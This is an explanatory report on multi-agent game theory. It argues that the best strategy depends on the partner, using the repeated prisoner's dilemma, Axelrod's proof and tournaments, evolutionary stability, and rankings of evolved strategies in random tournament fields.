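# Whether the best strategy depends on the partner in multi-agent interaction

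## Games, payoffs and best responses

Multi-agent interaction is any situation in which two or more decision-makers act and the result for each depends on what the others do. Examples include drivers meeting on a narrow road, firms setting prices for the same customers, and robots playing on a football team. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such situations. Machine-learning researchers study them too, mostly with programs that learn to play from experience. Researchers in both fields usually cannot judge a strategy on its own, because its result also depends on the strategies the others use.

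Each decision-maker is a *player*, whether a person, a firm or a program. In this report, a player's *partners* are all the other players, enemies as well as teammates. Much of the literature uses "opponent" instead, and *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) applies that word to cooperative agents too.

### The parts of a game

The simplest model is the *normal-form game*. It has a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a *payoff function* for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of actions. All players choose once, at the same time, and then receive their payoffs. With two players, the game fits in a small table.

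Payoffs are utilities, so they represent everything a player cares about in an outcome, money or otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. The scale is arbitrary, so adding 100 to every payoff leaves the game essentially unchanged (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009, *Multiagent Systems*).

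A *strategy* is a rule that specifies a player's action in every situation the game can produce. Machine-learning papers call it a *policy*. In a one-shot game, the rule can be as short as "choose left", or it can be a *mixed strategy*, which picks among the actions at random with set probabilities. In a *repeated game*, the same players play the same normal-form game repeatedly, and a strategy must specify an action after every possible history of moves. With two players and two actions each, three rounds allow 21 possible histories before a move, so each player has 2²¹ (about two million) strategies that don't use randomness.

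*Stochastic games* are more general still. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, describe them as collections of normal-form games in which the players' actions determine both the current payoffs and the probability of each game being played next. For example, when two fishing fleets share a lake, this year's catches determine the stock they compete for next year. A repeated game is a stochastic game with only one game in the collection.

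Games also differ in how far the players' interests agree. In a *common-payoff game*, all players receive the same payoff in every outcome, so their only problem is to coordinate. In a two-player *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Most situations lie between these extremes and are *mixed-motive games*, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

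### One player's objective

Some problems involve no partner, such as steering a delivery van through a city where traffic follows fixed probabilities. The standard model for these is the *Markov decision process*, a stochastic game with one player. The same action in the same state always gives the same probabilities of each reward and next state. J(π) denotes the expected total reward of a player who follows policy π. If there are finitely many states and actions, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones, there is always an *optimal policy*, which is at least as good as every other policy from every starting state. A learning program can search for such a policy and stop once it finds one.

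Now put a partner into the problem. The expected payoff needs a second argument, J(π, φ), where π is the player's own strategy and φ is the partner's. In a one-shot game it is the average of the payoffs in the table, each multiplied by the probability that the two strategies produce that combination of actions:

J(π, φ) = Σ π(a) · φ(b) · u(a, b)

The sum runs over the player's actions a and the partner's actions b, and u(a, b) is the player's payoff when the player chooses a and the partner chooses b. With several partners, φ stands for all their strategies together.

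If the player knows φ and φ is fixed, the player can treat the partner as part of the environment, and the problem becomes a single-agent one again. A strategy π that maximizes J(π, φ) for that φ is a *best response* to φ. There may be several best responses. For example, when two actions tie for best, any random mixture of them is also a best response.

The best response can change with φ. Shoham and Leyton-Brown conclude that the idea of an optimal strategy for one player loses its meaning here, since "the best strategy depends on the choices of others." Game theorists most often use the *Nash equilibrium* instead, a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided that players may randomise. An equilibrium is stable in that no player gains by departing from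 it alone. As advice to a single player, however, it is conditional, because there is no assurance that the partner will play the matching strategy.

### When the partner matters and when it does not

In some games the best choice is the same against everyone. The famous case is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Shoham and Leyton-Brown tell it as a story about two people sharing a network. Correct software slows its transmissions when the network clogs, while defective software keeps sending. If both use correct software, each suffers a delay of 1 millisecond, and if both use the defective kind, 3 milliseconds. If only one does, that user has no delay at all and the other waits 4 milliseconds. With the payoffs usual in research on the game, the table looks like this (the player's own payoff comes first in each cell):

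| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a partner who cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 against one who defects. If the partner cooperates with probability q, defection earns 1 + q more than cooperation. This is positive for every q from 0 to 1, so the player does not need to predict what the partner will do. A strategy *strictly dominates* another if it earns more against every possible partner strategy, and it is *strictly dominant* if it strictly dominates all the player's other strategies. Defection is strictly dominant for both players, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. The dilemma is that both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

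Defecting is the best choice against either kind of partner, but the payoff still depends heavily on the partner. A defector gets 5 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector. Shoham and Leyton-Brown remark that dominant strategies like this are rare in games that nobody designed to have them.

Compare two drivers heading towards each other in a country without traffic rules. Each must pick a side of the road, and both do well if they pick the same one:

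| | Partner goes left | Partner goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner goes left with probability q, the expected payoff is q for going left and 1 − q for going right. Left is the best response when q is above one half, right is the best response when q is below one half, and the two are equally good when q is exactly one half. Both drivers going left is a Nash equilibrium, as is both going right, and the payoffs in the table favour neither. Even though the drivers have no conflict, a driver who knows the payoffs still needs to know something about the other driver to choose a side.

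### What a player can guarantee

A player who knows nothing about the partner can at least ask how bad things could get. For each of its strategies π there is some partner strategy that makes J(π, φ) smallest. The *security level* is the best of these worst cases:

max over π of min over φ of J(π, φ)

A *maxmin strategy* guarantees a player at least the security level in expectation, whatever the partner does. In the prisoner's dilemma the security level is 1, and defection guarantees it. In the driving game it is one half, and a driver who picks a side by tossing a fair coin guarantees it by matching any partner half the time.

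A guaranteed payoff of 1/2 is low in a game where two coordinated drivers get 1 each, and guarantees often mean giving up higher possible payoffs in this way. The strategy that provides the guarantee also need not be an equilibrium strategy. In the Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to see a film together but prefer different ones. Each gets 2 for seeing their preferred film together, 1 for seeing the other film together, and 0 for going alone. In one equilibrium, both randomise, each choosing their preferred film with probability 2/3, and each expects a payoff of 2/3. The security level is also 2/3, but a player guarantees it by choosing their preferred film with probability only 1/3. A player who keeps to the equilibrium mixture has an expected payoff of just 1/3 if the partner always goes to the partner's own preferred film.

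Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that in a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives each player exactly their security level, and the equilibrium strategies are the maxmin strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each throw with probability 1/3 guarantees an expected payoff of 0, and no strategy guarantees more.

Uniformly random throws in rock-paper-scissors are safe, since they earn exactly 0 in expectation against every partner, but they are not always the best response. Against a partner who always throws rock, for example, paper wins every round, while random throws only break even on average. Shoham and colleagues illustrate this with human rock-paper-scissors championships, whose winners, they write, are never equilibrium players. The champion among 495 entrants in Toronto in 2005 credited his success to reading his competitors' minds. Shoham and colleagues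 admit that the example is partly a joke, and a champion's account of his own win is weak evidence, but the expected payoffs do not depend on it.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Repetition makes the partner matter even in the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers label the game's four payoffs T (the temptation to defect on a cooperator), R (the reward for mutual cooperation), P (the punishment for mutual defection) and S (the sucker's payoff), with T > R > P > S. The values in the table above, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, are the most common in the literature, according to *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*. Most versions for repeated play add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players who take turns exploiting each other do worse than two who always cooperate. With the values above, players who take turns average 2.5 a round, compared with 3 for players who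 cooperate.

How the game ends makes a difference. If both players know which round is the last, neither has any future to protect in that round, and both defect. The round before it then has no bearing on the future either, and the same reasoning runs back to the start. Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that perfectly rational players may cooperate once the number of rounds is infinite or uncertain. The usual model therefore has a *continuation probability* w, the chance after each round that another follows. If u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on are the player's expected payoffs in successive rounds, supposing that those rounds take place, then

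J(π, φ) = u₀ + w·u₁ + w²·u₂ + …

The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), or ten when w is 0.9. The same formula applies to an endless game in which the player gives each round w times the weight of the one before.

Five strategies recur throughout the research on this game:

- *Always cooperate* and *always defect* are what their names suggest, and pay no attention to the partner.
- *Tit for tat* cooperates in the first round and from then on copies the partner's previous move.
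- *Generous tit for tat* also cooperates first and answers cooperation with cooperation, but forgives a defection with some probability g between 0 and 1.
- *Grim trigger* cooperates until the partner defects once, and defects in every round after that.

The table below gives a player's expected total payoff from using the strategy on the left when the partner uses the strategy at the top, for w = 0.9 and g = 1/3.

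| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit for tat | Generous tit for tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Always defect** | 50 | 10 | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Generous tit for tat** | 30 | 6 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Grim trigger** | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The 14 in the second row, for instance, is 5 from the first round, when tit for tat cooperates, plus 1 for each of the nine further rounds the players can expect. Always defect scores highest in the first two columns and lowest in the other three. When w is large enough, no strategy, listed or not, is best against every partner.

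Four of the five rows look nearly alike because those strategies never defect first and the table assumes that nobody makes mistakes. Their results differ once mistakes occur. Under grim trigger, a single mistake ends cooperation permanently. If two players both use tit for tat and one defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, the first copies it back, and they keep alternating until another accident intervenes. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes that if mistakes keep occurring, the long-run average falls to that of two players who choose at random, which is 2.25 a round with these payoffs instead of 3. Generosity helps players recover from mistakes. Between two generous players with g = 1/3, an accidental defection sets off two retaliatory defections on average before one player forgives. But generosity also makes a player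 easier to exploit. In the table, a constant defector takes 26 from a generous partner and only 14 from a strict one.

### Three ways a partner can vary

So far φ has been a fixed rule, and the simplest uncertainty is about which rule it is. For example, a partner might always defect or might play tit for tat. A fixed rule can still produce changing behaviour, since a player using tit for tat copies the other player's last move. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues give the example of a predator that repeatedly meets a prey with several strategies. The predator has to decide whether to assume that the prey is trying to minimise the predator's reward, playing its part of an equilibrium, or acting as a teammate, and whether to prepare for just one of these possibilities or all of them.

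Partners differ too in how they learn. Many revise their strategies in the light of experience, and then, as Hernandez-Leal and colleagues put it, the learning target moves. A single-agent learner can settle on one fixed optimal strategy, whereas a player whose partner is also learning may find that yesterday's best response is out of date. Strictly speaking, a learning method is itself a rule from histories to moves, so it fits into φ like any other. But it gives the player's moves a second effect, on what the partner comes to do later. Shoham and colleagues show how much this can matter with a small game:

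| | Partner plays left | Partner plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is strictly dominant for the row player if the game is played once. Over many rounds, an attentive partner will respond to a steady Down by playing left, and the row player will earn 2 a round. A steady Up leads the partner to play right, which earns the row player 3 a round.

Finally, partners differ in their goals. These goals do not appear in J(π, φ), which counts only the player's own payoff, but they are often the best clue to φ. If the partner in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma cares about the sum of both payoffs, cooperating gives it 6 instead of 5 when the player cooperates and 5 instead of 2 when the player defects. Cooperation is then its dominant strategy, and a player who knows this can predict its move without having seen it play. When the player's own aim is to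 give the partner what it wants, the partner's preferences are part of the player's payoff, so if they change, the standard for judging the player's strategy changes too.

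## Why no strategy is best against every partner

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Axelrod (1984) proved that when the continuation probability w is high enough, no strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma is best against every partner. This result covers all possible strategies, not only the five in the table.

### Axelrod's proof

Suppose first that the partner always defects. Cooperating then earns 0 in a round and defecting earns 1, and nothing the player does will change the partner's behavior. A best response must therefore defect in every round, including the first.

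Now suppose the partner uses grim trigger. A player who never defects earns R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − w). A player who defects in the first round earns T once and at most P in each round after it. Never defecting is therefore a best response when

R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w), that is, when w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the usual payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Delaying the defection doesn't help, because it scales the gain and the loss by the same power of w. So when w is above 0.5, the player must cooperate in the first round to do best against grim trigger, but defect in that round to do best against a constant defector. Because the player makes that move before seeing anything the partner does, no strategy can be best against both.

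The figure of 0.5 comes from this pair of partners, and other pairs give lower figures. For example, a partner might defect in the first round, then cooperate forever if the player cooperated in that round and defect forever if not. Cooperating in the first round loses the player 1 but lets the player earn 5 instead of 1 in every later round, so it is worthwhile whenever w is above 0.2. When w is below 0.2, later rounds count too little to make up for even the smallest loss from cooperating, so always defecting is best against every partner, as in the one-shot game.

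Axelrod contrasts this with chess, where a master can safely plan for the most damaging reply because the opponent is trying to find it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who plans for the worst expects defection and so defects, which against grim trigger earns 14 points instead of 30 when w is 0.9. Axelrod's practical example is the United States Congress, where a member benefits from helping a colleague who will return the favour later, but not one whose future behaviour won't change in response. He notes that turnover at each two-yearly election fell from about 40 per cent in the republic's first forty years to 20 per cent or less, which in his terms is a rise in w.

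### Partners who act alike until one defects

The proof does not rule out a strategy that does nearly as well as possible against every partner. Tit for tat earns 9 against a constant defector, where the best possible is 10, and 30 against grim trigger, which is the best possible. A player might settle for a strategy like this, which loses a point while identifying the partner and then adjusts. But some partners are much harder to tell apart than these two.

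When w = 0.9, no strategy is best against both always cooperate and grim trigger. As in the earlier table, permanent cooperation earns 30 against either, while permanent defection earns 50 against always cooperate and 14 against grim trigger. The best response to always cooperate is therefore to defect in every round, but a player facing grim trigger does best by never defecting. Cooperating never reveals which strategy the partner uses, because both cooperate in return. The player can find out only by defecting, and if the partner uses grim trigger, the player learns this too late to save the cooperation.

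What the player should do depends on how likely each partner is. If p is the probability that the partner uses grim trigger, permanent defection has an expected payoff of

14p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 36p

and permanent cooperation earns 30 for certain. Cooperating is at least as good when p is 5/9 or more. Waiting doesn't improve the decision. A player who cooperates for n rounds and defects from then on earns 30 + 20wⁿ with always cooperate and 30 − 16wⁿ with grim trigger, so the possible gain and the possible loss shrink together. Nor does p change in the meantime, because both partners were certain to cooperate.

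At even odds, defection has the higher expected score, 32 points against 30. A player who knew the partner's strategy in advance would expect 40, the average of 30 and 50, and no strategy can make up the 8-point difference without that knowledge.

No strategy is best against both grim trigger and always cooperate because the player can't undo grim trigger's reaction to a defection. If tit for tat replaces grim trigger, the player can defect once, cooperate in the next round and see what the partner does in that round. This test gives a total of 29.3 against tit for tat and 48.2 against always cooperate, slightly below the best possible 30 and 50. Irreversible reactions also limit what a learning algorithm can guarantee against a partner who adapts.

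### Stability in a population

The probability p can also stand for a share of a population. Suppose many players meet at random in pairs, and strategies that earn more become more common because their users leave more offspring or because others copy them. A strategy could then be best in a weaker sense than the one Axelrod ruled out, by doing best against the partners it meets once nearly everyone uses it rather than against every conceivable partner.

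The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price made this precise in 1973. A strategy A is *evolutionarily stable* if, for every other strategy B, one of two conditions holds:

- J(A, A) > J(B, A), or
- J(A, A) = J(B, A) and J(A, B) > J(B, B).

While B is rare, almost everyone's partner uses A, so the strategy that earns more against A does better. If both earn the same against A, the one that earns more in the few meetings with B does better.

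Axelrod used a looser condition, *collective stability*, which requires only that A be a best response to itself, meaning that J(A, A) is at least as large as J(B, A) for every B. Always defect meets this condition for every w. With the usual payoffs, tit for tat meets it when w is at least 2/3. Grim trigger needs only 0.5, but tit for tat needs more because a player can also exploit it by alternating between defection and cooperation. When w is 0.9, alternating earns 26.3 against tit for tat and constant defection earns 14, both less than the 30 from cooperating.

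Under the definition above, the two ideas of stability differ even for strategies that never defect first, although Axelrod wrote in a note that they coincide for such strategies. If A is tit for tat and B is always cooperate, all four payoffs are 30, so neither condition holds.

*No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) argues that for every pure strategy, meaning one that does not randomise, there is another that it cannot drive out. When two players use the same pure strategy without error, they follow a single sequence of moves, and many other possible histories never occur. Another strategy can prescribe the same moves along that sequence and different ones elsewhere. It earns exactly what the original earns, so the original has no advantage over it.

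The twin gains nothing from such a tie, but the tie breaks as soon as a third strategy is present. *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996) gives an example in which nearly everyone uses tit for tat. A few newcomers use *tit for two tats*, which defects only after two defections in a row, and mutation keeps supplying a few players of *suspicious tit for tat*, which defects in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

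With w = 0.9, tit for tat earns 23.7 against suspicious tit for tat, which defects on the first move, because the two then take turns defecting. Tit for two tats earns 27 against the same partner because it overlooks the first defection and the partner then copies its cooperation. Tit for two tats also does as well as tit for tat against everyone else in the population, so it spreads without relying on chance.

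Brembs reports that Boyd and Lorberbaum's result holds for every w above the smaller of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S), which is 1/3 here, and that Lorberbaum extended it to mixed strategies in 1994. Boyd and Lorberbaum thought the result cast doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions about the evolution of reciprocity. It undercuts the claim that tit for tat is secure once it is common. Axelrod's calculation that no single newcomer earns more than 30 against tit for tat is still correct, because twins earn exactly 30.

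### How one strategy displaces another

Tit for two tats can be invaded too. A player who alternates between defection and cooperation never provokes it and earns 40.5. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, call this kind of two-step change an *indirect invasion*. A twin spreads first, often by chance alone, and then a third strategy enters that could not have invaded the original population.

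In one example, everyone starts out playing tit for tat. Always cooperating does equally well in this population, so the share c of players who do it drifts up and down at random. The first player to always defect earns 14 from each tit-for-tat partner and 50 from each unconditional cooperator, or 14 + 36c on average. This exceeds the 30 that the others earn once c passes 4/9. The same calculation applies to a single player facing an unknown partner, and in both cases always defecting earns more than cooperating when fewer than 5/9 of the possible partners retaliate.

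Cooperation can also return to a population of constant defectors. In that population, suspicious tit for tat behaves exactly like constant defection, because there is no cooperation for it to copy. A strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner earns 8.1 against constant defectors, less than the 10 they earn from each other. Against suspicious tit for tat it earns 27, because its partner copies its opening cooperation. With these payoffs, it can invade once a little over a tenth of the population has drifted to suspicious tit for tat.

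García and van Veelen report that when a repeated game is likely enough to continue, no strategy resists every indirect invasion. Many strategies are *neutrally stable*, meaning that no rare newcomer does better than they do, but for each of them, some newcomer does equally well and can spread, which lets a third strategy invade.

To see whether this happens in practice, they simulated populations of small programs that could grow to any size. In each generation, the programs met in random pairs and left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and mutations occasionally changed part of a program. The simulations used a temptation payoff of 4 and w = 0.75. Large populations spent almost all their time at Nash equilibria but kept leaving them, swinging between cooperation and defection. Indirect invasions made up more than 80 per cent of moves between equilibria in populations above 500,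 and up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000.

García and van Veelen conclude that more intelligent strategies would not end the cycles, because the theory already allows for every deterministic strategy, including those that no computer could run. They think the amount of cooperation over the long run depends mainly on which mutations arise and how often, so a population might cooperate most of the time even though no single way of cooperating lasts.

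### What mistakes change

Twins survive because some histories never occur. If players sometimes defect when they meant to cooperate, or cooperate when they meant to defect, every finite history has some chance of occurring, and a twin that responds badly to one of them does worse as a result. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) uses this to qualify the earlier result, showing that when there is always some chance of a mistake, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable, provided it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves.

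Ordinary tit for tat does not meet this condition. Suppose one player defects by accident and w = 0.9. If both players stick to tit for tat, they fall into the alternating retaliation described earlier, and the player who slipped earns 23.7 over the rest of the game. That player would earn 27 by accepting one retaliation and continuing to cooperate. Boyd found that always defect and a modified version of tit for tat both meet the condition.

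Few simple strategies pass a test of this kind. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021) examines the sixteen deterministic strategies that depend only on the previous round. Three of them can be the best response to themselves whatever happened in that round: always defect, a form of grim trigger that also defects after the player's own defection, and *win-stay, lose-shift*, which repeats its last move after a payoff of T or R and switches after P or S. Win-stay, lose-shift qualifies only if T + P is less than 2R. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, T + P equals 2R, so only always defect and grim trigger qualify.

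Neither of those sustains cooperation once mistakes occur, so stability is a poor guide to how well a population does. For strategies that do sustain it, *Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game* presents a model in which mistakes make some conditional cooperators stable only if the benefits of cooperation are neither too low nor too high relative to the costs.

Boyd's result restores the possibility that a common strategy can keep rare ones out. It doesn't determine which strategy that will be, because always defect and the modified tit for tat both qualify, and a population near one is under no pressure to move to the other. The result also doesn't contradict Axelrod's proposition, since a strategy that is the best response to itself can still do poorly against a partner who plays differently. Mistakes eventually reveal whether a friendly partner uses always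 cooperate or grim trigger, but a player whose accidental defection reveals grim trigger has already lost that partner's cooperation.

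## How rankings change with the field of opponents

Much of the evidence on which strategies do well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma comes from computer tournaments. In a *round-robin* tournament, every entrant plays every other entrant, and often a copy of itself as well. An entrant's score is its average payoff over all these matches. In a field of n entrants, φ₁ to φₙ, strategy π scores

[J(π, φ₁) + J(π, φ₂) + … + J(π, φₙ)] / n

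An entrant's average score in a tournament equals the payoff it would expect against a random member of the field. The winner is therefore the entrant that does best on average against that mixture of partners, and another entrant could win if the mixture changed.

### A three-strategy example

The table shows how always cooperate, always defect and tit for tat score in three fields, using the payoffs given earlier for w = 0.9. The scores include matches between copies of the same strategy.

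| | Always defect and tit for tat | The same plus always cooperate | The same plus a second tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 12 | 24.7 | 22 |
| **Tit for tat** | 19.5 | 23 | 24.8 |
| **Always cooperate** | not entered | 20 | 22.5 |

Tit for tat easily wins when the only other strategy in the field is always defect. Adding always cooperate, which finishes last, puts always defect in first place, because always defect scores 50 points against the newcomer and tit for tat scores only 30. Adding a second copy of tit for tat then moves always defect from first place to last. The payoffs between any two strategies stay the same throughout.

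The ranking also depends on whether each strategy plays a copy of itself. Without those matches, always defect wins the two-strategy field by 14 to 9, because tit for tat loses the 30 points it earns with its own copy.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979, Axelrod invited scientists who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs for a round-robin tournament. He received 14 and added one that chose its moves at random. Each match lasted exactly 200 rounds with the usual payoffs, and each program also played a copy of itself. Two programs that always cooperated would earn 600 points each, and two that always defected would earn 200 each. Tit for tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won with an average of 504 points, and the runner-up, listed as T&C, averaged 500.

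The eight programs that were never the first to defect finished in the top eight places. They scored about 600 points against one another, so their order depended almost entirely on their results against the other seven programs. Axelrod called two of those seven, Downing's and Graaskamp's, "kingmakers". Tit for tat scored 597 against each. T&C scored 601 against Downing's program but only 310 against Graaskamp's, and Nydegger's program, which came third, scored 158 against Downing's and 433 against Graaskamp's.

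Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, list the scores for every pairing. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who entered tit for tat.) Averaging those scores over smaller fields shows how much the kingmakers mattered:

| Field | Winner | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 programs | Tit for tat, 504 | 1st |
| Without Graaskamp's | T&C, 514 | 2nd, 498 |
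| Without Downing's | Nydegger's, 509 | 2nd, 498 |
| Without both | Nydegger's, 515 | 8th, 490 |

Removing either kingmaker costs tit for tat the win. Without both, it finishes behind all seven of the other programs that never defect first.

Rapoport and his co-authors changed the format instead. They split the 15 programs into three groups of five, held a round-robin in each group, and sent the three winners to a final. Over all 756,756 possible splits, T&C won 30.0 per cent of the tournaments, S&R (originally sixth) won 24.8 per cent and tit for tat won 11.0 per cent. Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program, but its good results against the kingmakers rarely helped it in the final, because most finalists were programs that never defect first.

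These finals are better evidence about tit for tat's original win than about the merits of T&C. Programs that never defect first earn almost identical scores from one another, so a point or two can decide a final. When Rapoport and colleagues match only the top eight programs, S&R wins and tit for tat ties for last, but the eight totals are within about five points of each other, out of roughly 4,790.

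Counting match wins instead of points changes the ranking even more. Tit for tat never outscores a partner, so it comes last in wins. Across the 15 programs, the rank correlation between points and wins was −0.10, and in a 2004 tournament with 223 programs it was −0.45. But the payoffs already represent everything a player cares about, so outscoring the partner adds nothing unless the player has some other standard in mind.

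Axelrod's second tournament had 63 programs, including one that chose its moves at random. The entrants had received his analysis of the first tournament but did not know how long the matches would last. He drew five match lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds, and used them for every pair. Tit for tat won again. A second win in a larger field is stronger evidence than a single win, but the two fields were not independent because the new entrants had learned from the first results.

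Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the runs, and Otto Borufsen's program, a more elaborate relative of tit for tat, won 31 per cent. Because some of the programs choose at random, the same field can produce different winners. Danny Champion's program, second in the original tournament, came twelfth in the rerun. Knight and colleagues found and corrected a bug in it, but could not tell whether the bug had affected Axelrod's result.

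Knight's blog post on the work, *A new preprint* (2025), describes how the researchers then ran a tournament of every strategy in the Axelrod-Python library, an open collection that now holds more than 250. The best of Axelrod's second-round entrants came sixteenth. When the researchers instead added one to four newcomers to the original field, tit for tat still won a large share of the tournaments. Knight thinks this suggests that the original field suited tit for tat unusually well. The result also follows from averaging scores across opponents, since four newcomers would make up only 6 per cent of the enlarged field and could change the average scores only slightly.

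### Thousands of random fields

Adding entrants to one historical field does not show what happens in fields of a different make-up. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) addressed this in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies* by drawing the fields at random. In each of about 11,400 trials, they chose between 3 and 195 strategies from a library of 195 and ran four tournaments with them, about 45,600 in all. The four formats were:

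- a fixed number of rounds, from 1 to 200;
- a fixed number of rounds with *noise*, a chance in each round that a player's move flips to the opposite one;
- a constant chance that the match ends after each round;
- both noise and a constant chance of ending.

The noise and ending probabilities ranged from 0 to 1. At high noise levels, noise reverses most of a strategy's moves, so the main analysis covers only tournaments in which these probabilities were at most 0.1. That left 1,150 tournaments with noise, 1,134 with a random ending and 117 with both.

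To compare results from fields of different sizes, Glynatsi and colleagues used a *normalised rank*. A strategy that finishes R places behind the winner in a field of N has a normalised rank of R/(N − 1), so the winner gets 0 and the last entrant gets 1. They then took each strategy's median over all the tournaments it entered. The leaders were:

| Format | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
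| Fixed length | Evolved HMM 5 (0.007) | Evolved FSM 16 (0.010) | EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 (0.011) |
| Fixed length, noise | DBS (0) | Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 (0.008) | Evolved ANN 5 Noise 05 (0.013) |
| Random ending | Evolved FSM 16 (0) | Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 (0.013) | MEM2 (0.027) |
| Random ending, noise | Raider (0.022) | MEM2 (0.037) | Prober 3 (0.039) |

"Evolved" marks strategies produced by automated training, and "Noise 05" means that the training included 5 per cent noise. DBS (Desired Belief Strategy) is a human-designed strategy for noisy games.

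A median of 0 means that a strategy won at least half the tournaments it entered. A caption in the paper incorrectly states that DBS's median of 0 means it won all of its tournaments.

Few leading strategies kept their rank when the tournament format changed. Evolved HMM 5 came first in the fixed-length format without noise, ninth with noise, fourth with a random ending, and outside the top 15 with both. Raider won the format with both but made the top 15 in no other. Glynatsi and her co-authors conclude that no strategy in the collection performed well in every format it entered.

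Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05, a 16-state machine, did, however, finish in the top four in every format. It was the only strategy to make the top 15 in all four. The evidence is weakest for the format with both noise and a random ending, because the average strategy took part in only about 60 of that format's 117 tournaments.

Tit for tat appears in none of the top-15 lists, and its normalised ranks follow a roughly bell-shaped curve. *Gradual*, which answers each new defection with a longer run of defections before making peace, was less consistent, doing very well in some tournaments and very badly in others. Its median rank was still better than tit for tat's in three of the four formats.

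Across all strategies, those that cooperated more tended to rank better in plain fixed-length tournaments (a correlation of −0.32, where a lower rank is better) and worse in noisy ones (+0.30). The link between cooperation and worse ranks was stronger in tournaments with both noise and a random ending (+0.60).

Most winners cooperated at a rate close to their tournament's average. This held in every format except the one with both noise and a random ending. It may help explain tit for tat's early success, since copying the partner's last move brings a player's cooperation rate close to the average.

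The finding is of limited use as advice. A strategy that cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors will end up near the field's average anyway, so the match may be a side effect of responding well. Matching the average is also not enough to rank highly, since tit for tat stays close to it and still misses every top-15 list.

Advice on forgiveness also depends on the format. Glynatsi and her co-authors recommend generosity in noisy tournaments and prompt retaliation in short matches. Across all strategies, though, cooperating more often after being exploited went with a worse rank in every format. This link was much weaker in noisy tournaments than in the other formats once the analysis controlled for other traits. That fits the recommendation but does not show that extra generosity would improve a strategy's rank.

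### Trained strategies and the word "dominant"

Most of the "Evolved" strategies come from earlier work by some of the same researchers. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained lookup tables, small neural networks and other kinds of program against more than 170 opponents from the same library. They usually started with 40 candidates and scored each against the training opponents. They then kept the best ten, filled the other places with altered and recombined versions of the candidates, and repeated this for 500 generations. This procedure searched for a best response to a random member of the training field.

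Harper and colleagues then ran a 176-strategy tournament 50,000 times, with 200 rounds per match. Trained strategies took the top 11 places by median score. The leader, EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, averaged 2.955 points a round. It looks up each move in a table, based on the partner's first two moves and both players' last two moves. Tit for tat won none of the runs.

This result is strong, but it doesn't establish dominance in the game-theoretic sense, which would have to hold against every partner. The strategies that led this tournament never defect first, so against a constant defector they earn less than they would by always defecting. When w is high enough, Axelrod's proof rules out dominance for any other strategy too.

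In the paper's title, "dominant" means having the highest average score against a particular collection of opponents, many of which were also used in training. With 5 per cent noise, DBS scored higher than all the trained strategies, averaging 2.573 a round against 2.534 for the best of them, but it did not win with 1 per cent noise. Harper and his co-authors state that the best settings for a trained strategy depend on the opponents. Trained strategies still did well in later tests against random fields, which is reassuring, but those fields were drawn from the same library.

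The ranking by match wins was again quite different from the ranking by score. Always defect and an equally aggressive strategy each beat about 162 of their 175 opponents. Zero-determinant strategies, which are designed to force a fixed relationship between the two players' payoffs, were also near the top. None of the 15 strategies with the most match wins was among the 15 with the highest scores.

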